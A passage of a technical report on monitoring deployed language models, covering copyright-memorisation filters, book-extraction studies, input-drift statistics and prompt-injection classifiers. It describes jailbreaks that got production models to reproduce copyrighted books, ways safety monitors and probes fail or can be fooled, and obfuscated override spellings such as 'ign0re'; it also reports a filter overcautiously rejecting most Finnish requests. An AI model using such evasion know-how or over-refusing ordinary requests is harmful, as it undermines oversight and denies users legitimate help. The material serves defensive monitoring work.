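A system can use a filter to find copied passages and then rewrite them, instead of changing single tokens. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, BloomScrub. Its Bloom filter holds every 25-character string in the protected text, and the system merges consecutive matches into one quotation. A 50-character quotation produces 26 consecutive matches, so an isolated false match has little effect. If the longest quotation exceeds a limit, a language model rewrites the answer, given a list of the quotations in it. The system then checks the new version, and after several failed attempts it can refuse to answer.

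Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on news articles, then gave it the start of each article and compared its output with the real continuation. The table shows the length of the longest match in characters.

| Protection | *New York Times* articles | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text | 542 | 575 |
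| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

Without protection, about 20% of answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters from the collection, and BloomScrub reduced this to at most 0.1%. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers on the first collection and 5.6% on the second. Refusing to give those answers reduced both figures to zero, so guaranteeing that no quotation exceeds 50 characters would mean refusing roughly one in every ten to twenty answers.

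Some of those refusals would be unnecessary. For example, the full name of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has 62 characters, so any answer that includes it breaks a 50-character limit. The guarantee also covers only word-for-word quotations from the indexed text. But rewriting usually moves an answer further from the source than MemFree does, because the second model can rephrase whole sentences. Rewriting takes much more computation than a look-up, but only answers that the Bloom filter has flagged need it.

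### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Average rates of memorisation hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.15 on the second half. In a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near this threshold.

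Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 90.9% of the Harry Potter book, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. For Pythia 12B, the figure was below 0.5% for both books. An operator with limited memory for a filter might get the most from it by indexing the best-known works first.

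Those models had no safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
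| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude and GPT-4.1 produced this text only after a jailbreak, while the other two complied with a direct request. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The book is also an extreme case. Across the study's eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered 10% or less, though Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*.

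Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without an output filter, so their study does not establish how much the filters helped. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early attempts, but they still recovered three quarters of the book. GPT-4.1's figure was low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Newer models and filters may perform differently, and results for famous novels are weak evidence of how often models reproduce personal records.

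Exact matching also understates how easily a model reproduces a passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that an older Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 35.8% chance of producing one of three identical or nearly identical versions. OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested exactly, and 2.57% when near-copies were counted.

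Near-copies take more computation to measure than exact copies because there are so many of them. Computing the probability of one exact continuation takes a single pass of the model. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The 2026 study instead searches for the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability, and computing it takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

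### Completing text that is no longer in the training data

A model may complete a long passage word for word even if it was not explicitly trained on that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collecting 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete. They then removed those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

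After only exact copies of the 50 tokens were removed from their training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. Removing every stretch of text that shared a 5-gram with a passage reduced this to about 1%, which is still roughly 1,500 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the original data for every remaining passage they looked up. Stricter filtering removed most of these, leaving mainly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that the models had composed a complex passage independently. In a second experiment, they trained models on altered copies of a recent text that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with it, and some of the models could then reproduce the original.

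N-gram overlap is a poor definition of memorisation. When n is large, a text counts as absent from the training data even if the model has learned it from near-copies, while a small n makes almost every text count as present because of ordinary phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n works well and recommend that developers also report other measures of similarity.

This also affects how an operator should build an output filter. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove an article, and the developer deletes every exact copy and retrains the model. If the model still reproduces the article, a filter built from the publisher's own copy would catch it, but one built from the new training data would not, because that data no longer contains the article.

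### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define memorisation without using n-gram overlap. They count a training text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it).

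If the shortest prompt that produces a 24-token quotation has four tokens, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 6 and the quotation counts as memorised. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8 and the quotation doesn't count. The reasoning is that a short prompt can't contain all the information in the text, so the rest must come from the model.

To search for the shortest prompt, Schwarzschild and colleagues used GCG, the algorithm that finds adversarial suffixes, and tried shorter prompts after each success and longer ones after each failure. With models below 7 billion parameters, this took a few minutes on one GPU for easily compressed texts and up to about ten hours for others. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model has not memorised a text.

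For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, 47% of famous quotations had a ratio above 1, compared with 11% of paraphrased versions. No random token sequences or sentences from news articles published after the model's training had a ratio above 1. The ratio can also reveal memorisation when a model refuses to repeat the text. A Llama 2 chat model refused to give famous quotations when instructed not to, but the search still found a short prompt that produced each of the five quotations tested.

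Because zlib compresses text without using the model, its compression ratio can serve as a stricter threshold for the ACR. The earlier example of "Thank you for waiting." repeated ten times shrinks under zlib from 230 bytes to 33, a ratio of about 7. A model can probably produce this text from a short instruction to repeat the sentence, so an ACR above 1 would be weak evidence of memorisation. If the ACR has to exceed zlib's ratio, the prompt for this 50-token text can have at most seven tokens. The delivery note shrinks only to about 170 bytes, a ratio of 1.35, so its 60 tokens would count as memorised with a prompt of up to 44 tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in their main tests, but found that far fewer texts counted as memorised when they instead used the ratio from a compressor designed for short texts.

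Even a few minutes per text is too slow for checking live answers. The ratio is suitable for auditing a few important texts, while zlib can process millions.

### Fuzzy matching and detectors of personal data

Fuzzy matching allows for small differences between an answer and the protected text. For example, the measure Ahmed and colleagues used on books finds runs of matching words, joins runs separated by at most two words, and discards results shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words.

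Suppose a model copies 120 words but changes every tenth one. A 10-word filter finds nothing, because the longest unbroken run has nine words. The fuzzy measure joins the twelve runs into one passage with 108 matching words and counts it as copied. But it needs the full protected text, since a Bloom filter doesn't record where each n-gram came from. With a minimum of 100 words, the fuzzy measure would also miss Anna Berg's record.

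Personal details are often too short for passage matching, so a trained detector suits them better. It learns from labelled examples to recognise names, addresses and telephone numbers by their form and context.

| Method | What it needs | Anna Berg's record, reworded | A novel with every tenth word changed | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 10-word matching | An index of protected n-grams | Misses it | Misses it | A common phrase or the name of a law |
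| Fuzzy matching of long passages | The full protected text | Misses it | Catches it | A long quotation that the user is entitled to see |
| Detector of personal data | A trained model | Probably catches it | Not designed for it | A restaurant's public telephone number |

A detector of personal data can flag a record that nobody indexed, but it can't tell whether the details are private, public or invented. An operator with a list of private records could use the detector to pick out names and numbers, then look up only those in an index of the list. The restaurant's number would then pass the check, and rewording the rest of Anna Berg's record would no longer hide her address.

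## Detecting that inputs have changed

Thresholds and error rates hold only for text like that used to measure them, so operators want to know when their inputs have changed.

A monitor can check whether a single input is unfamiliar or whether the whole stream of inputs has changed. If one input is unfamiliar, the system can decline to answer or pass it to a person. If the stream has changed, the operator needs to reset thresholds and repeat tests. A stream can change without containing any unfamiliar input. Suppose 5% of a service's prompts are normally in Spanish. No single Spanish prompt is unusual, but a month in which 40% of prompts are in Spanish is a large change. Conversely, one bizarre prompt in a million has almost no effect on a monthly average.

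### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the style or subject area changes but the task does not, as when a system that rates film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the change affects what the right answer depends on, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

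They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar member. One detector was the perplexity of GPT-2 after training on the familiar set. The other was confidence, the probability that a classifier trained on the same set gave to its top label. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did on both semantic shifts. The table shows five of the pairs.

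| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity, AUROC | Confidence, AUROC | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
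| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | Not applicable |
| Four categories of encyclopaedia entry | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | Not applicable |

A classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that distinguish its labels. A classifier trained on film reviews stays confident on restaurant reviews because praise for either uses many of the same words. Perplexity detects this change better because it depends on every word, including "waiter" and "parking". Confidence is better at detecting a new news topic, because the article still reads like news but fits none of the labels the classifier knows.

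The evidence on semantic shifts is thin because it comes from only two pairs, both testing topic classification. The models were also small, and when Arora and colleagues tried a larger classifier on one background shift, it closed most of the gap.

The last column of the table matters most to an operator. Perplexity separated film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews. An alarm based on perplexity would have detected the change correctly, but there was no drop in accuracy to warn about. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports the same problem with systems that generate text, such as machine translation systems. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs sometimes removed inputs that the system handled well and kept ones that it handled badly.

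### Why simple inputs look familiar

Perplexity does far worse than guessing on some unfamiliar text. Arora and colleagues also ran both detectors on the Stress Test, an existing set of automatically generated sentence pairs meant to expose models' weaknesses. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 on pairs containing the phrase "and true is true" five times in a row, and 0.045 on pairs whose second sentence repeats most of the first but swaps a word for its opposite. An AUROC of 0.045 means that the unfamiliar text scored as more familiar than ordinary text in about 95% of comparisons. Repetition makes text easy to predict, and Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use it to fool this kind of detector.

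Models of images have the same weakness. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained models on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher probabilities than unseen CIFAR10 photographs, so using low probability to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.083.

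To find out why, Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. None of these images resembled the training photographs, but the models gave them higher probabilities as they became simpler. Across all the datasets, an image's probability was closely correlated with its file size after ordinary image compression, with smaller files getting higher probabilities. For models trained on CIFAR10, the correlations were above 0.9 in absolute value.

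Their correction subtracts the compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Here p(x) is the model's probability for input x, and L(x) is the size of x in bits after compression. Both terms are divided by the number of values in the image. A compressor also works as a predictor, so S compares a predictor trained on familiar data with an untrained one. A high S means the trained model has little or no advantage, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

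Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 5 under the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 2.5 under both. The house number looks more familiar if we use only the model's probability. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives the photograph a score of −1.5 and the house number 0, so the photograph then looks more familiar.

The table gives AUROCs for two types of image model, Glow and PixelCNN++, both trained on CIFAR10.

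| Unfamiliar images | Glow, probability alone | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, probability alone | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Similar photographs (CIFAR100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction helps most when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones. It adds little when the two sets are similar photographs, and in one case it made detection worse. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

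Serrà and colleagues suggest that a text compressor could play the same role for text, but they tested only images. Figures from earlier sections suggest how S would behave on text. Wikipedia text takes about 0.7 bits per byte under Llama 2 and 3.8 under gzip, so S is about −3.1. "Thank you for waiting." repeated ten times, with the loss assumed earlier, takes about 0.2 bits per byte under the model and 1.1 under zlib, so S is about −1. The repeated sentence looks more familiar than Wikipedia by the model's probability alone, but less familiar by S. Both scores are well below 0, one of the cut-offs that Serrà and colleagues propose, so an operator would have to set the threshold using a sample of ordinary text. The score would probably also flag harmless repetition, such as a long form with the same heading on every page.

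*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem differently. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would doubt that it was the same coin, because nearly all sequences from that coin have around 60. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's probability is close to the usual value, rather than whether it is high. A text monitor using this test would flag unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high. Serrà and colleagues note that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same type, so it suits streams better than single prompts.

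### Distances inside the model

A monitor with access to a model's internal activity can use it instead of probabilities. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a model they had trained to summarise BBC news articles. For the probability-based approach, they measured the perplexity of the model's summary rather than that of the article.

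For the internal measure, they averaged the model's final-layer activity over all tokens, which gives one vector z for each text. They computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (which records how much the vector's components vary, separately and together) from 10,000 familiar examples. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

With one component, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. If familiar texts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a text at 16 has a distance of 6² / 2² = 9.

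Some texts are far from the mean of any collection, so Ren and colleagues use a relative distance, which is a text's distance from the familiar collection minus its distance from a broad sample of web text. If web text has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the text at 16 has a relative distance of 9 − 2.56, or 6.44. A text at 11 has a relative distance of 0.25 − 1.21, or about −1, which means it fits the familiar collection better than it fits web text.

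The table gives AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles, all measured on the summaries.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Informal stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity worked reasonably well as a warning when the model received stories or dialogues, but it was slightly lower for the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries than for the BBC ones, as if they were more familiar. This may be partly because the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that may well have been easy to predict.

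Distances also failed in one case. For a translation model, relative distance on the input had an AUROC of 0.389 on legal texts, no better than perplexity's 0.392. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so they may not have been very unfamiliar to the model even though they came from a different source.

Once the model has processed a text, the distance takes almost no extra computation. But the operator needs a sample of familiar texts and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services rarely have. The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that familiar texts form a single cluster, which Darrin and colleagues found to be false for text generators. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) avoids the assumption by measuring the distance to the nearest examples in a reference pool. With either measure, the operator has to recompute the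 reference values if an update to the model changes the vectors. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that systems with safety classifiers built on such vectors typically assume that the vectors stay nearly the same after an update.

### Rejection rates by language

A change of language is often harmless, but it can greatly increase the number of prompts a filter rejects. Boreiko and colleagues built a token-pair filter from an officially English-only collection, and it rejected one of their 300 English test requests. They then translated the requests into twelve languages and ran the translations through it.

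| Language | Requests rejected | Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | English | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese, Korean | 0.0% |

The requests were harmful, but the filter only checks for rare token pairs, so it would probably reject ordinary requests of similar length at about the same rate. It would then reject about two in three of a Finnish speaker's requests just because they were in Finnish. Rephrasing would seldom help, because the new wording would still be Finnish.

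This is hard to see in an overall rejection rate. If a tenth of an English service's prompts came from German speakers, the overall rate would rise from 0.3% to only about 3.2%, even though the filter would reject 29% of the German speakers' prompts. Operators should measure rejection rates by language. They can use a sample of ordinary prompts to set a threshold for each language, or switch the filter off for languages they have not tested.

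The filter let all 300 Chinese requests through, but Boreiko and colleagues did not report whether it would stop a Chinese attack, so the zero rejection rate does not show that it works in Chinese. They attribute the differences in rejection rates between languages to word structure, since languages such as Finnish and Hungarian build long words with many endings. But Russian and Turkish also have many endings, and their rejection rates are lower than that of French. The differences are probably partly due to the tokeniser, which was designed mainly for English and breaks much Chinese and Korean text into single characters or parts of characters. Pairs of these small pieces recur often, so few look rare.

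### Comparing one period with another

To monitor a stream of prompts, an operator chooses a reference period, computes a statistic such as perplexity for each prompt in that period, and counts how many values fall in each range. The operator then does the same for a later period and compares the two histograms. The system needs to store only the counts, not the prompts.

A common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

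PSI = sum over all ranges of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the operator uses three ranges of perplexity.

| Perplexity | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| 20 to 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 100 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change, so this operator would do nothing. But the share of prompts with a perplexity above 100 has grown from 20% to 30%. If the service refuses all of them, it now refuses half again as many prompts as before, for the same volume of traffic.

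The rule of thumb also doesn't account for chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use these limits without reference to error rates. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the right limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of ranges. If nothing has changed, the index divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of ranges, where n and m are the numbers of prompts in the two periods.

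| Ranges | Prompts in each period | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0034 |

An index of 0.06 could easily arise by chance with 100 prompts in each period, but not with 10,000. With ten ranges and 100 prompts, the index exceeds 0.25 by chance alone nearly one time in five. On a large service, almost any change is statistically significant, including many that are too small to matter.

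*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that this index for categories and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous values have become standard in commercial monitoring tools for language models. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, 50% of the old prompts and 40% of the new ones have a perplexity below 20, so the gap is at least 10 percentage points. The test doesn't require anyone to divide the values into ranges, which would be an arbitrary choice.

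False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 a year. *SHIFT-JEV* instead sets each alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a change ever trigger an alarm. Its detectors include CUSUM, the running total described earlier for finding suffixes within a prompt. Here it adds up small departures from the baseline over many inputs. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

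### When a change matters

N-gram frequencies can replace perplexity in such a comparison. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) counted short character sequences in two sets of online comments and compared the counts by Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to at most 1. They set the alarm threshold at 0.30 and also tracked how a trained classifier of toxic comments performed on each set.

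When the inputs changed from the Jigsaw dataset to DynaHate, whose examples people had written to be hard to classify, the distance was 0.28, too small to set off the alarm. The classifier found only 71% of the toxic comments, although Xin and colleagues had calibrated it to find 85%. A slightly lower limit on the distance would have caught this change, and they describe their limits as choices specific to the experiment.

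Xin and colleagues also compared earlier and later comments from the same source. The distance was only 0.08, but the share of comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points. The classifier still found 84.5% of toxic comments, almost exactly the calibrated rate, so these figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that it had become more likely to miss them. The later sample probably just contained more toxic comments. That change still matters to moderators, and it hardly affects n-gram counts.

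*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A histogram of perplexities can reveal only feature drift. After an election changes the prime minister, users may ask the same question in the same words, but last year's answer is wrong. Conversely, a new button that pastes a whole document into the chat would change both prompt length and perplexity, perhaps without adding any risk.

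The system can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves and its refusal policy among what may drift. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reports from March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently without an announced update. Developers noticed after about a week, and no monitoring alert had gone off. Input statistics could not have revealed this because the prompts had not changed. Detecting it requires comparing outputs in the same way, for example by the distribution of their lengths.

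*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the most detailed recent account of monitoring a deployed system. It describes ProxyDrift, which monitors an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent developers from reading the prompts, so after each session a language model inside the protected system sorts the conversation into categories for properties such as intent, tone and subject. The system records four further properties directly, including language and number of words. Only these labels leave the protected system, and a daily job turns them into histograms.

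For each property, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance d between real traffic and a test set, and compares it with the average distance after shuffling the test set's shares among the categories:

alignment = 1 − d / (average distance after shuffling), or 0 if this is negative.

If d is 0.2 and the average after shuffling is 0.5, the alignment is 0.6. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to properties that largely duplicate one another.

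Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files had an overall alignment of 0.284 with a week of traffic in April 2026, while a synthetic set built to match the traffic had 0.917. The assistant's average accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic set, so the hand-made set had probably made the assistant look better than it was. But a language model wrote the synthetic requests, and part of the drop could be because they are harder in ways the histograms do not measure.

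Levit and colleagues also checked which properties help predict whether users are satisfied. In 5,293 rated conversations, only seven properties gave a stable signal, including sentiment, intent and the number of words. Most of the others gave almost none. An operator could use such a check to decide which histograms to set alarms on.

Measuring the error rate itself is more direct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from another model. This takes more work than a histogram, but an alarm means that the system is making more mistakes. An operator could run the histogram all the time and collect more labels when it changes, as long as some regular labelling continues in order to catch changes that the histogram misses.

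### Perplexity as a warning about other monitors

Unfamiliar text can also make other monitors less reliable, such as truthfulness probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these probes work on text with an unusual form.

They took true and false statements from four datasets and altered them with typos, extra punctuation, negation, Yoda's inverted word order, and translation into French and Spanish. For each altered dataset, they measured the average perplexity and trained new probes, analysing more than 2,000 probes across ten models. They also tested a method that asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

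On the original statements of the simplest dataset, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Their accuracy fell as perplexity rose, across datasets and model families. The size of the effect varied widely, with a slope of −1.53 for the largest Llama model and −0.07 for a small Gemma model, so an operator would have to measure it for the model in use. Replacing perplexity with average n-gram counts from a model's training data led to the same conclusions, which suggests that simply looking up these counts could give a similar warning.

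Haller and colleagues trained the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between training and test text cannot fully explain the decline. The models' internal activity itself separated true from false less clearly. A deployed probe, trained once on ordinary text, might do even worse.

An operator could check a probe on labelled statements in several ranges of perplexity. If its AUROC were 0.95 in the lowest range and 0.75 in the highest, the system could send high-perplexity statements to a person instead of relying on the probe. Haller and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their results are averages over whole datasets, so they support a warning about a batch of unusual text better than one about a single statement. Perplexity is also an unreliable way to compare subjects, because subjects with lower perplexity did not always have more robust probes.

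Translation is the main exception, because it weakened the probes without measurably raising perplexity. A model that has read a lot of French can predict French sentences easily and still separate true ones from false ones less well.

Developers use reward models to score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, in training and sometimes as a check on finished answers. These models also become less accurate on translated text. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, and it picked the better of two English summaries 72.3% of the time. Translating both the prompts and the summaries into French, Spanish or German lowered its average accuracy to 64.4%. Translating only the prompts lowered it to 70.3%, and translating only the summaries to 65.7%.

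LeVine and colleagues tried to detect the translations from the reward model's own scores. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.77, and a threshold that caught 95% of the fully translated examples also flagged 60% of the English ones. An ordinary language detector would almost certainly do better, and an operator who relies on perplexity to warn that other monitors may be unreliable should also run a language detector.

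## Choosing between a cheap statistic and a learned classifier

Operators can screen prompts for attacks with a statistic such as perplexity, or with a classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. A classifier can catch fluent attacks that perplexity misses, but it needs labelled examples, usually takes more computation, and makes errors of its own.

### Five ways to screen a prompt

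The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it uses | Data it needs | Extra computation per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text statistic | How predictable or repetitive the text is | A sample of harmless prompts to set the threshold | From almost none to one pass of a small language model |
| Word-frequency classifier | Which words and word pairs occur | Labelled prompts, preferably thousands | A look-up and an addition for each word |
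| Small fine-tuned model | Words in context | Labelled prompts and a pretrained model | One pass of a model with roughly 50 to 200 million parameters |
| Probe | The main model's internal activity | Labelled prompts or conversations that the operator has run through the main model | Almost none if the main model is processing the prompt anyway |
| Guard model | The meaning of the prompt, and often of the answer, under a safety policy | A large labelled collection, which the guard's developer usually supplies | One pass of a model with a billion parameters or more |

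A perplexity filter with its own scoring model can take more computation than a fine-tuned classifier. NVIDIA's perplexity checks use gpt2-large, which has 774 million parameters, about twelve times as many as the small classifier DistilBERT.

A word-frequency classifier first gives each word or word pair in a prompt a value, called TF-IDF:

value = (times the word occurs in the prompt) × ln(number of training prompts / number that contain the word).

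A word that occurs once in the prompt and in 1% of the training prompts has a value of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the same word occurred in 90% of the training prompts, its value would be only about 0.1. Most software uses a slight variation on this formula and scales the values so that long prompts don't automatically get higher values.

The classifier then multiplies each value x by a coefficient c learned from the labelled examples, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

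probability of attack = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …))),

where b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Words that are more common in attacks get positive coefficients. Word order matters only within pairs, so the classifier can't tell an instruction from a discussion of that instruction if both use the same words.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

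Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, compared a word-frequency classifier with two fine-tuned models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. They trained all three on the same 27,093 prompts to detect prompt injection. The table shows the detectors' results on prompts not used in training.

| Test | Word frequency | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of prompt, F1 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
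| Familiar kinds of harmless prompt, share flagged | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Medical, legal, financial and code prompts, F1 | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| Disguised attacks, share caught | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Harmless security-related prompts from public collections, share flagged | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Harmless security-related prompts written for the test, share flagged | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

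On familiar prompts, the word-frequency classifier and DeBERTa have similar F1 scores, but the word-frequency classifier flagged about four times as many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct. The word-frequency classifier's error rates imply that about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

DeBERTa kept its lead on unfamiliar subjects, but DistilBERT fell behind the word-frequency classifier. On prompts about code, DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks, while the word-frequency classifier caught 91.6%. Both flagged about a quarter of harmless legal prompts, although DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs. An operator therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model will do better on a new subject just because it did better on familiar prompts.

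The strong results on disguised attacks show only how well the detectors recognise kinds of disguise they have already seen. The test used digits in place of letters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, and invisible characters, all of which also appeared in the training data. A word-frequency classifier can learn a coefficient for "ign0re" only if that spelling occurs in its training data.

### The words behind the false alarms

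The security-related prompts in the test discuss attacks, system prompts or model behaviour without trying to override any instructions. Shire and Kim used the word-frequency classifier's coefficients to explain some of the false alarms. Apart from those for very common words, some of the highest coefficients were for terms that people also use when they discuss security.

| Word | Coefficient |
|---|---|
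| tool | 5.88 |
| internal | 5.83 |
| disregard | 5.18 |
| system | 5.11 |
| guidelines | 5.03 |
| instructions | 4.53 |
| hidden | 4.06 |

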